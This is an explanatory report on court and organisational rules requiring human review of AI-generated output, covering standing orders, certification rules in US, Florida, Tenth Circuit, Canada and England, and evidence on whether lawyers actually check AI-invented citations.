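# Rules that require human review of AI output, and whether people follow them

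## What is a human-review rule, and how can anyone tell whether it is obeyed?

A human-review rule, or review rule for short, is an organisation's requirement that a person check what an AI system has produced before anyone files, publishes, sends or relies on it. Courts, newsrooms, scientific journals, hospitals and companies have written such rules since ChatGPT brought AI-written prose into ordinary office work. Some organisations forbid AI altogether, some only ask people to say that they used it, and others name a person who must do a particular check. It is harder to find out whether people do the required checks than to find out what the rules say.

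Draft opinions in the chambers of Henry T. Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, normally go through several levels of review, including a cite-checking tool. On 20 July 2025 the court docketed an order that had skipped this review, which a law clerk had drafted with the help of Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool. The defendants pointed out errors, and the court replaced the order on 23 July. Three months later Wingate (2025) wrote to the courts' administrators that someone had posted an early draft by mistake, and he called the cause "a lapse in human oversight". Another federal judge, Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey, also withdrew an AI-assisted opinion. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that the errors in the two judges' orders included misquoted state law, people who did not appear in the case and fake quotations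 attributed to defendants.

### Why organisations ask for review

The language models behind ChatGPT and similar tools write by predicting which words are likely to come next. This produces fluent sentences whether or not they are true, and a model can give a correctly formatted reference to a court case that doesn't exist. A reference, quotation or case that an AI tool invented is a fabricated citation, often called a hallucinated citation.

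How often AI tools hallucinate depends on the tool and the task. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked the resulting citations, more than 8,000 in all, against two case databases, CourtListener and Westlaw. The early GPT-4o models did much better than the GPT-3.5 models before them, but the later GPT-5.1 did worse than they had and invented 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so checking them took more work. Tools that search a legal database before they answer also hallucinate, at a rate of 17% to 33% according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and rates from different tests are hard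 to compare, but the figures explain why an organisation would want a person to check the output.

### Four kinds of rule

Suppose an analyst in a city planning office uses a chatbot to draft a twelve-page report on flood defences. The report cites twenty publications and quotes an engineer from an interview the analyst recorded. The office might have one or more of four rules.

| Rule | What it requires here | What breaks it | What satisfies it even if the report is wrong |
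|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI use | The analyst writes the report without a chatbot | Any use of the chatbot, even if every line is correct | Inventing a reference unaided |
| Disclosure rule | The report carries a note that AI helped to write it | Leaving out the note, even after a full check | Adding the note and checking nothing |
| Verification rule | Someone compares the twenty references with the publications and the quotation with the recording | Leaving any of them unchecked, even if all turn out to be right | Checking everything the rule lists and missing an error elsewhere |
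| Sign-off rule | The head of planning approves the report before it goes out | Publishing without the approval | Approving the report unread, unless the rule says what approval involves |

All four kinds of rule exist in practice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) quotes Judge Neals, who said that his chambers banned generative AI in legal research and drafting but that a law school intern used ChatGPT anyway, "without authorization, without disclosure". UNC Law Library describes a state court verification rule, which requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal judiciary, recommended in its interim guidance of July 2025 that court staff review and independently verify all AI output, but only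 that they consider whether to disclose, and to whom.

Disclosure of AI use doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the output, since a person who hides AI use may have checked every line and a person who announces it may have checked nothing. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose its origin, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. An unlabelled article may therefore be one that an editor checked carefully. The *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), a voluntary code for complying with the article, adds in a recital that the label informs people about a text's artificial origin and is not meant to tell them how trustworthy it is. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency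 of AI-Generated Content*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for AI systems already on the market. Undisclosed AI text found in a survey is evidence of possible breaches of disclosure rules, but other evidence is needed to tell whether anyone checked the text.

### The parts of a rule

A rule can read well and still leave out the part that would make it work. The rule Wingate adopted after the July incident requires a second law clerk to independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before it reaches the judge. It also requires all cited cases to be printed from Westlaw and attached to the final draft.

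The rule applies to every draft, whether or not AI was used. This makes it stronger than a rule that covers only AI-assisted work, which relies on drafters to admit they used AI, and the intern in Neals's chambers did not admit it. Someone other than the drafter does the checking.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a check. Liu and colleagues sort false legal citations into five types: a case that does not exist, a real citation attached to the wrong case name, a wrong page reference, a misquotation, and a real case cited for a point it does not support. A database lookup exposes the first two, but the other three require the text of the opinion. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, divides the work in much the same way and adds two kinds of error that a careful reader of the cited case could still miss: a decision that a later court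 has overturned, and an argument that damages the client. Someone who says "I checked the citations" may therefore have spent ten seconds on each case or half an hour. Printing a case from Westlaw confirms that it exists, but somebody still has to read it to see whether it supports the point it is cited for.

Asking a chatbot whether its own work is right does not count as a check either. In a trademark case in New York, a defence lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), he said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never cite-checked it himself. AI can still help with checking if something outside the model supplies the answer. When Liu and colleagues planted false citations in excerpts from real briefs, GPT-5 with access to legal databases and the web found 82.8%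 of them, nearly 20 percentage points more than without it. With access, it found every non-existent case but only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Wingate's cite-checking tool also uses AI, and his clerks verify its work.

Wingate mentions no signature from the second clerk in his letter, so the rule has a reviewer but no certification, meaning a signed statement that a required check was done. Lawyers do sign what they file in US federal courts. The Administrative Office explains that under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a signature represents, among other things, that the filing is warranted by existing law. The signer vouches for the result, but the rule does not specify how the signer must check it.

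The printed cases are the record of review in Wingate's chambers. They show that someone retrieved each case, which is more evidence than most sign-off rules leave, but they do not show what comparisons the second clerk made, or when. The judge sees the record when the draft arrives, and the letter does not assign anyone to check it later. Wingate wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct but did not say what it was. In the New York case, the court entered a default judgment against the client and ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59.

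### Three levels of compliance

An organisation that reports compliance with a review rule may mean that its staff completed the form, that they carried out the review, or that the review caught the errors. Each can be true without the next. If the head of planning signs off a flood report without opening it, the form is complete but the review is nominal, meaning that it is recorded as done although nobody checked the content. If she reads the report carefully and finds one of its two fabricated citations, the review took place, but its miss rate, the share of errors the reviewer fails to catch, is 50%.

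*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, distinguishes substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial review and formal sign-off. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) finds a similar distinction between two European laws. It contrasts Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, whose application depends on whether a human was present in the decision chain, with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that high-risk systems be "effectively overseen", a standard that rubber-stamping does not meet.

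Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is a well-known psychological cause of the gap between the levels. A reviewer affected by it reads a fluent page, notices nothing odd and approves it, although comparing it with the source would have exposed the mistake. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes the result as review that turns into confirmation, while the organisation still treats the reviewer's presence as evidence of control.

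In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared 41 policy documents that mandate or recommend human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people work with such systems. He concluded that the great majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, so the policies give a false sense of security. His evidence comes largely from tools that score or predict, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It may apply only partly to checking text, because a reviewer can be certain about a citation after looking it up, which isn't possible with a prediction about reoffending. His concern applies more directly to the parts of a document that call for judgement.

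Each level needs its own evidence. Completed forms are easy to count, but they show only that people filled them in. For the review itself, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, proposes indicators such as how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the machine. The paper argues that a reviewer who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, regardless of the documented process. The arithmetic supports this once the reviewer has passed enough drafts. If 5% of drafts contain an error and errors fall at random, the chance that 200 drafts are all error-free is 0.95 multiplied by itself 200 times, or less than one in 25,000. For 20 drafts the chance is about 36%, so a reviewer who has made no corrections by then may simply have had none to make.

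Frequent corrections are weaker evidence of good review than an absence of corrections is of poor review. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well as the figures. A reviewer could reach a high rate by correcting only punctuation. To learn whether reviewers catch errors, someone must know which errors were there, for instance by planting some in the output.

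If a fabricated citation reaches the public, any review that took place failed to catch it. A non-existent case in a published document is strong evidence that nobody checked the citation, because looking up a case takes moments. But an honest reviewer could miss a citation that slightly overstates what a real case held.

### Counting breaches without a denominator

Most of what the public knows about broken review rules comes from lists of cases that somebody caught. The best known is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026, and six months later Hicks put the total above 2,000, with more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal has addressed the AI use in more than a passing reference, and he notes that the total number of fake citations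 is necessarily larger. His count is a rough minimum for that total, since he also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It is a less reliable guide to breaches of review rules, because some filers will not have been subject to any rule that mentions AI.

To turn a count of known breaches into a rate, we would need to know how many documents people prepared with AI and how likely a breach is to be discovered. Nobody has either number.

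detected breaches = AI-assisted documents × breach rate × chance of detection

Take 100 detected breaches in a year. Every figure in this table is invented, to show how far the answer can move.

| AI-assisted documents | Chance of detection | Breaches implied | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 50% | 200 | 0.1% |
| 200,000 | 5% | 2,000 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 200 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 2,000 | 10% |

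The same 100 cases could come from a profession in which one document in a thousand breaks the rule or from a profession in which one in ten does.

A detection chance as low as 5% is plausible, because a skipped check comes to light only if the unchecked text contains an error, someone notices it, and a court writes about it. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, and if each citation fails independently, about half of all briefs with ten citations would contain no invented case, and skipping the check on those would leave no trace. If readers notice one error in five and courts mention half of those (both figures are again invented), the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%.

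Comparisons between groups and between years have the same problem. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classed 64% of his 100 British entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms, but he cautions that these figures do not establish comparative rates of error. Judges may check one group's filings more closely, and one group may use AI more. The collection also mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents, so its total is not a reliable minimum. Changes between years are also hard to interpret. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More use would raise the count even if everyone's habits stayed the same, as would better tools for spotting fake citations.

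The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told the Senate in October 2025 that it knew of such incidents anecdotally but did not track them nationally. It collects data on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases.

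## What do courts require of people who use AI to prepare filings?

*Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, prompted several judges to write the first orders on AI. Two personal injury lawyers filed a ChatGPT-generated brief that cited nonexistent cases, and Judge Castel issued his opinion on sanctions on 22 June 2023. UNC Law Library describes it as the first high-profile instance of a lawyer using invented authority in a brief. Castel appended one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two major legal research services, still loaded its full text into their databases, then removed it within a few days.

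### The duty that already existed

Castel punished the lawyers under Rule 11, which is not specific to AI. A lawyer or self-represented party who signs or files a paper in a federal civil case certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the paper has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will.

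Judges have said specifically what a reasonable inquiry means for citations. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation case in Brooklyn, a defence lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to find cases and cited them without confirming them. Judge Brodie held in October 2026 that Rule 11 requires lawyers to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. She found a violation but imposed no sanction. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) explains that Rule 11 sanctions are discretionary and limited to what is needed to deter a repeat, and that a magistrate judge had already warned the lawyer. A lawyer who files an invented case in federal court therefore breaks a rule that predates ChatGPT, but may not be sanctioned.

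### The first standing orders

A standing order is a judge's general instruction for every case before that judge. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 such orders on AI in February 2024, from about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges. More than a third dated from May to July 2023, after the *Mata* brief came to light. Most allowed AI as long as filers disclosed what the AI had produced and certified that it was accurate. Judge Kobayashi of Hawaii also required filers to name the tool. A few orders only reminded people of duties they already had, and a few banned AI-generated content outright. Judge Michael Baylson of Pennsylvania, who wrote one of the earliest orders, said he was "not banning AI", according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

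### What individual judges demand

Since 1 December 2025, every filing before Judge Nina Wang in Colorado has needed a certificate on "the use, or non-use, of generative AI", signed by everyone who helped to draft it. Under Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people who used AI must also certify that the filer "or another human" personally reviewed any language the AI drafted, even if someone edited it afterwards, and that every citation refers to a real authority. Wang may strike a filing that lacks the certificate, but the party can file again. Her sample certificate for a brief written without AI is a single sentence saying so, which means that lawyers who don't use AI make no promise about the accuracy of their quotations beyond what Rule 11 already covers.

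Judge Moe's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026) contains two certifications, and each filing must reproduce one of them verbatim, under penalty of perjury. Moe accepts "only strict compliance", reasoning that the court should not spend its time deciding whether an inexact certification is good enough. A person who used AI describes how and swears, "I personally read every case", while a person who did not use AI acknowledges an obligation to read each cited case but does not swear to having done so. Parties also had ten days to certify their earlier filings or withdraw them. Although the order is titled a standing order, its text refers to filings "in this case", the one in which Moe entered it.

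Other judges require a more detailed description of the check. Judge Cronan of the Southern District of New York requires a certificate "describing in detail the steps taken to verify the accuracy" of the authorities and factual assertions that the AI generated, as quoted in Yeary's survey of such orders for the Drug and Device Law blog. A lawyer who checked nothing would have to make up the steps, which takes more deliberate dishonesty than leaving a stock sentence in place, but the court still relies on the lawyer's own account.

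Judge Olvera in the Southern District of Texas requires someone to check AI-drafted language "using print reporters or traditional legal databases" (print reporters are the bound volumes of published decisions), which rules out asking another chatbot. The parties file a certificate promising this at the start of a case, before anyone has written the briefs, so it cannot show that a check took place. According to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026), a court in Gray County, Texas, requires a person with a Texas law licence to verify the AI's contribution against a non-AI source. If the court reads that order literally, a litigant without a lawyer could not comply alone.

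Magistrate Judge Kang in the Northern District of California requires filers to identify the text that AI drafted and keep records of it in case the court asks. They must also keep their prompts, to show that they did not breach confidentiality when they used the tool. Yeary notes that the order does not require anyone to certify that a human proofread the text, though it tells people to use AI only "with competent training, knowledge, and understanding" of its limits.

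A few judges forbid the use of AI to prepare filings. Judge Newman in the Southern District of Ohio makes exceptions for legal search engines, internet search engines and Microsoft's office software, and a violation can lead to dismissal of the lawsuit. Judge Boyko in the Northern District of Ohio has the same rule. Judge Kacsmaryk in the Northern District of Texas writes that AI platforms have many uses in law but "legal briefing is not one of them", though a party who disagrees may ask permission and explain why.

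The exceptions are a weak point because search engines, office software and legal databases now include generative AI. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who had written several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. An order that exempts legal research tools and asks for nothing else would not cover that conduct. The Western District of North Carolina avoids this problem with a court-wide order that exempts AI built into traditional research tools from its ban, but still requires a certificate that a lawyer or paralegal has checked every statement and citation, however they were produced.

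Disclosure orders have a similar difficulty with definitions. UNC Law Library points out that AI has helped rank search results in Westlaw and Lexis for decades, so a lawyer required to disclose any "use of AI" may have used it without knowing. Moe's order deals with this by exempting "traditional" use of Westlaw, Lexis and search engines and requiring filers to disclose if they are still in doubt.

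### Rules for a whole court or state

Some courts have replaced or supplemented judges' individual orders with a single rule. The table lists the main rules as of the start of December 2026.

| Rule | Filings covered | What the filer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas, Local Civil Rule 7.2(f) | Briefs prepared with generative AI | Disclose the use on the first page; identify the AI-written parts if the judge asks | Adopted |
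| Southern District of California bankruptcy court, General Order 210 | Pleadings, motions and papers, where generative AI is concerned | Disclose and certify on a court form | Effective 1 January 2026 |
| Miami-Dade and Broward circuit orders | Filings prepared with AI | Disclose, and certify that someone verified the law and the facts | Preempted by the state supreme court |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | All documents filed in Florida courts | Certify that legal authorities exist and are accurately cited | Effective 15 June 2026 |
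| Tenth Circuit Rule 46.5 | All briefs, motions and papers | Certify that a human checked the authorities, the quotations and whether each authority supports its point | Effective 1 January 2027 |
| Texas Supreme Court proposal | All signed filings | Represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | No final order |
| State Bar of California proposal | Lawyers' submissions to courts | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Proposed |

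The Texas federal rule requires only disclosure. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California combines disclosure and certification in one attestation form, which it announced in *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) two weeks before the order took effect.

In January 2026, Florida's state trial courts for Miami-Dade and Broward counties began to require disclosure of AI use. The Miami-Dade order, quoted in Marbut's *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence* (2026), required a statement "on the face of the filing" and a certificate that someone had independently verified every factual assertion and citation. Broward also required the name of the tool, and its order covered discovery requests, in which one side demands information from the other. Penalties in both counties could be as severe as contempt and referral to the Florida Bar. WLRN's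 *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026) reported that both courts reissued their orders in May. The state supreme court preempted them little more than a week later.

In an administrative order of 28 May, the Supreme Court of Florida called the local AI orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but objected to the "patchwork" they had created (*In re*, 2026). The same day, it amended Rule 2.515 so that anyone who signs a document certifies its legal authorities (Jones Day, *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification*, 2026). Courts may sanction both lawyers and people representing themselves (Rabb, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*, 2026). Circuits then began rescinding their own rules, including the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit on 1 June (*2026 Admin Order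 26-24*, 2026). The change removed a confusing set of disclosure duties, but it also removed a check on factual assertions, which Miami-Dade's certificate covered. The statewide certificate covers only legal authorities.

In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Denver, proposed a rule that covered only documents prepared with generative AI. According to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), it too broadened the rule after public comment, and the final text applies "regardless of whether" AI helped. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, still describes it as a rule for filings that use AI, which was true of the draft. If a filing violates the rule, the court may treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, or affirm or dismiss the appeal, and it may also impose monetary sanctions.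 Baker Botts says the Tenth Circuit is the first federal appeals court to require human verification of every citation.

These rules differ most in how they treat a real case cited for something it did not decide. In the Tenth Circuit, the signer vouches that each authority supports the point it is cited for. The Texas proposal does not cover this error, as Baker Botts notes, and the phrase "accurately cited" leaves it unclear whether Florida's rule does. Demir reports this kind of miscitation in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database.

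Texas expected its amendments to take effect on 1 October 2026, but had not issued a final order two months later. The California proposal would change lawyers' professional conduct rules, so its text would not bind people who represent themselves. Connecticut has kept its rule specific to AI. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the state's judges now require filers to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and threaten sanctions that could end a case.

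### How many orders are there?

Nobody has an exact count of these requirements. The law firm tracker that comes up most often, Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, had 145 entries labeled "Requires Disclosure and/or Verification" in June 2026, 357 that suggested caution and 5 that prohibited AI. The tracker mixes orders with court decisions, and 159 entries concern consequences that courts imposed on lawyers or their firms. One entry can carry several labels (Wang's order has four), so the figures can't be added to get a total. The tracker also dates Wang's order 3 December 2025, two days after the date on the order.

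Comparing Ropes & Gray's 145 entries with Law360's 23 would overstate the growth in standing orders, because Law360 counted only federal judges' orders, while Ropes & Gray includes state courts. The number of documents is also a poor measure of how many people they affect, since a single rule now covers all of Florida and has replaced the orders of several circuits.

### The dispute over special rules

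Judges who issue these orders mostly say they want to give lawyers notice. Kang told Law360 that lawyers facing sanctions kept arguing they had not known AI could produce false information, and he saw his order as a way to teach them. Judge Pratter of Pennsylvania wanted lawyers to put "their own skin in the game". Moe argues that a filing full of invented cases takes little effort to prepare, but the court has to spend public money finding out that the cases do not exist. The certification is meant to make every filer recognise their Rule 11 obligations before that happens.

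Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell sits in the same Colorado court as Wang and has declined to issue an order on AI. In *Between hype and fear*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) argues that she can't judge whether a filing is accurate from knowing whether a lawyer used AI. She adds that a certificate may make a filing look more careful than it is, while bias and subtle framing go unnoticed. She also worries that small firms and people without lawyers will read disclosure rules as a warning not to use AI, while richer parties keep using it. She can already use Rule 11 to address inaccurate filings. Instead of an order, she publishes guidance that people should check their work, protect confidential information and take responsibility for what they submit.

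Another magistrate judge, Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois, issued an order and withdrew it almost a year later. According to Law360's tracker, he had come to find it unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

Maura Grossman, who teaches at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, told Law360 that lawyers might avoid AI altogether rather than comply. She noted that Judge Martínez-Olguín of California requires lead trial counsel to verify AI-generated content personally, but in large cases the lead lawyer usually doesn't check the citations. She also said that orders to keep every prompt may make lawyers fear exposing their work product, the material they prepare for a case, which opponents normally cannot see. Paul Grimm, a retired judge, added that lawyers who work before many judges will make mistakes if each judge has a different order. Daniel Linna of Northwestern University objected to bans on AI because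 they take a useful tool away from people who cannot afford a lawyer.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed in November 2023 to require a certificate that a human had reviewed any AI-generated text. Many lawyers commented that they were already responsible for accuracy, and in June 2024 the court dropped the idea and reminded them of their existing duties. In February 2026 it used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, for failing to verify AI-assisted briefing and for a lack of candour about it. *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit's notice declining the rule originally cited the wrong federal rule, a mistake that reading the cited provision would have revealed.

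*Fletcher* supports one of the critics' points, that courts can punish unchecked citations without a special rule. Supporters make a different claim, that a specific instruction changes what people do before they file. The National Law Review favours the Tenth Circuit's rule because it gives filers particular checks to build into their work, but concedes that the effect "remains unproven".

The two sides are also arguing partly about disclosure and partly about checking. Most of Grossman and Dominguez Braswell's objections concern rules that single out AI, so a rule that covers all filings equally, like the Tenth Circuit's, largely avoids them. Nobody has to decide whether a search engine counts as AI or admit to using a suspect tool. The complaint that such a rule repeats an existing duty still applies, especially if Brodie is right that Rule 11 already requires lawyers to read what they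 cite. The Tenth Circuit's rule does add a list of the checks, as well as penalties that can deprive the client of an argument.

In April 2026, *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* raised the question of whether a court may compel disclosure at all. The plaintiff asked Wang to set aside her own order, arguing that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, encroached on work product and amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang held that the arguments were "without merit". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) also rejects the First Amendment argument, since courts already require lawyers to state word counts and who has funded certain briefs. The ruling comes from the judge who wrote the order and does not bind other judges. Wang also does not ask for prompts in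 her certificate, so the decision does little to answer Grossman's worry about orders that require lawyers to keep them.

### Evidence and argument in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has proposed different rules for different types of court document. Its working group's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), published in February, would exempt uses such as transcription and spell-checking from any declaration. For trial witness statements, lawyers would declare that AI had not generated the content, including by rephrasing or strengthening what the witness had said. Experts would explain how they had used AI. Written legal arguments would need no declaration as long as they named the lawyer responsible. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Consultation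 On Use Of AI* (2026), the Council reasoned that barristers and solicitors already breach their professional duties if they present false citations to a court.

Respondents broadly agreed about legal arguments but disagreed about witnesses. The final report, which Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) dates to 29 October 2026, makes 15 recommendations and changes the witness proposal in two ways. The witness, not the lawyer, would make the declaration, and it would state that AI had not "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) adds that the declaration would be required whether or not the party has a lawyer, except for procedural statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves. Experts would have to declare AI use only if it generated or influenced the substance of their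 reports, and would then have to give enough detail for the other side to test the method.

The witness declaration is closer to a ban than to a review rule, because checking the text would not fix a breach. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The assistant might choose which events to emphasise or make one event sound like the cause of another. The employee could find nothing false in the result and sign it, even though it is no longer in their own words. Judges can look up a citation, but they have no similar way to check what a witness remembers.

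On lawyers' own arguments, the Council took a position similar to that of the American critics. It rejected a general duty to declare AI use and any requirement to get permission for it, and recommended that the rules require a named legal professional to take responsibility for each document. It also recommended a practice direction, an official supplement to the court rules, that would collect the existing case law on verification and sanctions. Litigants without lawyers were outside the working group's remit, but so many respondents raised them that the report calls for urgent guidance on their use of AI. These are still only recommendations, and the declarations will not be binding until the Civil Procedure Rules change.

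## Have court certification rules made lawyers check more?

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court, a national trial court that hears mostly immigration cases, has required a signed declaration with any filing that contains AI-generated content. The court received almost 28,000 filings in 2024. According to CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*, Chief Justice Paul Crampton said that "only three or four" of them, or about 0.01%, declared AI use. The share of documents was probably even lower, because one case can involve several documents and the 28,000 seems to count new cases, more than 24,000 of which were immigration cases.

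Crampton offered three explanations: people were not using AI, did not know about the rule, or were ignoring it. He had reason to doubt the first. *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025) quotes him as saying that when someone at a conference asks who uses AI, "you get more than half the room putting their hands up". The Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record a similar result from an immigration meeting. They also put the number of declarations at four or five by May 2025.

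A show of hands is a crude measure, and some of those lawyers may use AI only to check grammar, which needs no declaration. But the gap is too wide for that to explain it. If, hypothetically, only 1% of the 28,000 filings had contained AI-generated text, the court should have received 280 declarations, so receiving four would mean that about 99% of the required declarations were missing.

The court first tried to persuade people to declare their use of AI, promising in May 2024 not to hold a declaration against the person who made it. By November it had received two declarations, one in English and one in French, and it posted videos in which judges explained the rule. The English video had a little over 400 views when Schmitz (2024) reported on it in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*. Two or three more declarations arrived in the next six months.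 In June 2025 an associate judge ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally for failing to declare his use of AI. Crampton, who retired that October, called the order a signal and said the court would raise the amounts or begin contempt proceedings if it had to. He still described the number of declarations as very small.

These figures measure disclosure, not checking. Justice Alan Diner explains in the English video that a lawyer who asks AI for the leading cases must declare it even after a person has confirmed that the cases are real. The missing declarations may still lead to less checking by opposing lawyers, who have no particular reason to check more closely if AI use isn't declared. Crampton wanted the other side to know about AI use so that it would look harder at the citations, and Diner hoped that opposing lawyers would do most of the checking.

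The $100 case also shows how hard the rule is to enforce. The court discovered the lawyer's AI use because he cited two cases that did not exist. If he had looked them up and removed them, the court would probably never have known. The penalty for not declaring AI use falls mainly on lawyers who also didn't check its output.

There seems to be no comparable count for any American court. Court staff could easily count missing certificates where a judge requires one with every filing, as Judge Wang does in Colorado.

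### The growing list of cases

Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions on AI-invented material is now the usual evidence that the problem is getting worse. It held 116 decisions in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), 712 at the end of that December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

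The rising count does not show that courts' AI orders fail, even though courts issued more of them during the same period. Growing AI use also raises the count, and opposing lawyers had gained a reason to look for fakes. Bloomberg Government reports that these lawyers have learned to ask for the cost of contesting an AI-tainted motion. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

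False citations are still caught only some of the time. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a lawyer cited two non-existent cases and a false quotation to the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the other side missed all of it, which the judges said gave them "pause, albeit to a lesser degree". The lawyer denied using AI, then wrote to the court that the cases had been copied and pasted from another brief.

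Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the database's American entries in October 2026 and found 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The database doesn't record whether a standing order applied in each case. Law360 found such orders from only about 2% of federal judges in early 2024, so many of the cases may come from courtrooms that didn't require certification.

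The latest figures show a decline. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Part of this fall may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. Demir's October figures are 2,203 cases in total and 1,264 from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so more than 200 decisions from 2025 or before must have been added after the year ended. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way, though a fourth quarter heading for about 200 cases would have to grow a great deal to match the first. The count also depends on one man keeping up with the work. In December 2025, when he was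 adding five or six cases a day, Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

If the decline is real, either more careful lawyers or better software could explain it. The evidence on software is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented more citations than earlier models, but newer models have since replaced it. Judges may also have stopped writing about invented citations because they are no longer surprised by them.

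Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. This rate understates the chance that a brief contains such an error, because a large share of the 40 million cases will have ended without a brief, and the 955 include only errors that somebody caught.

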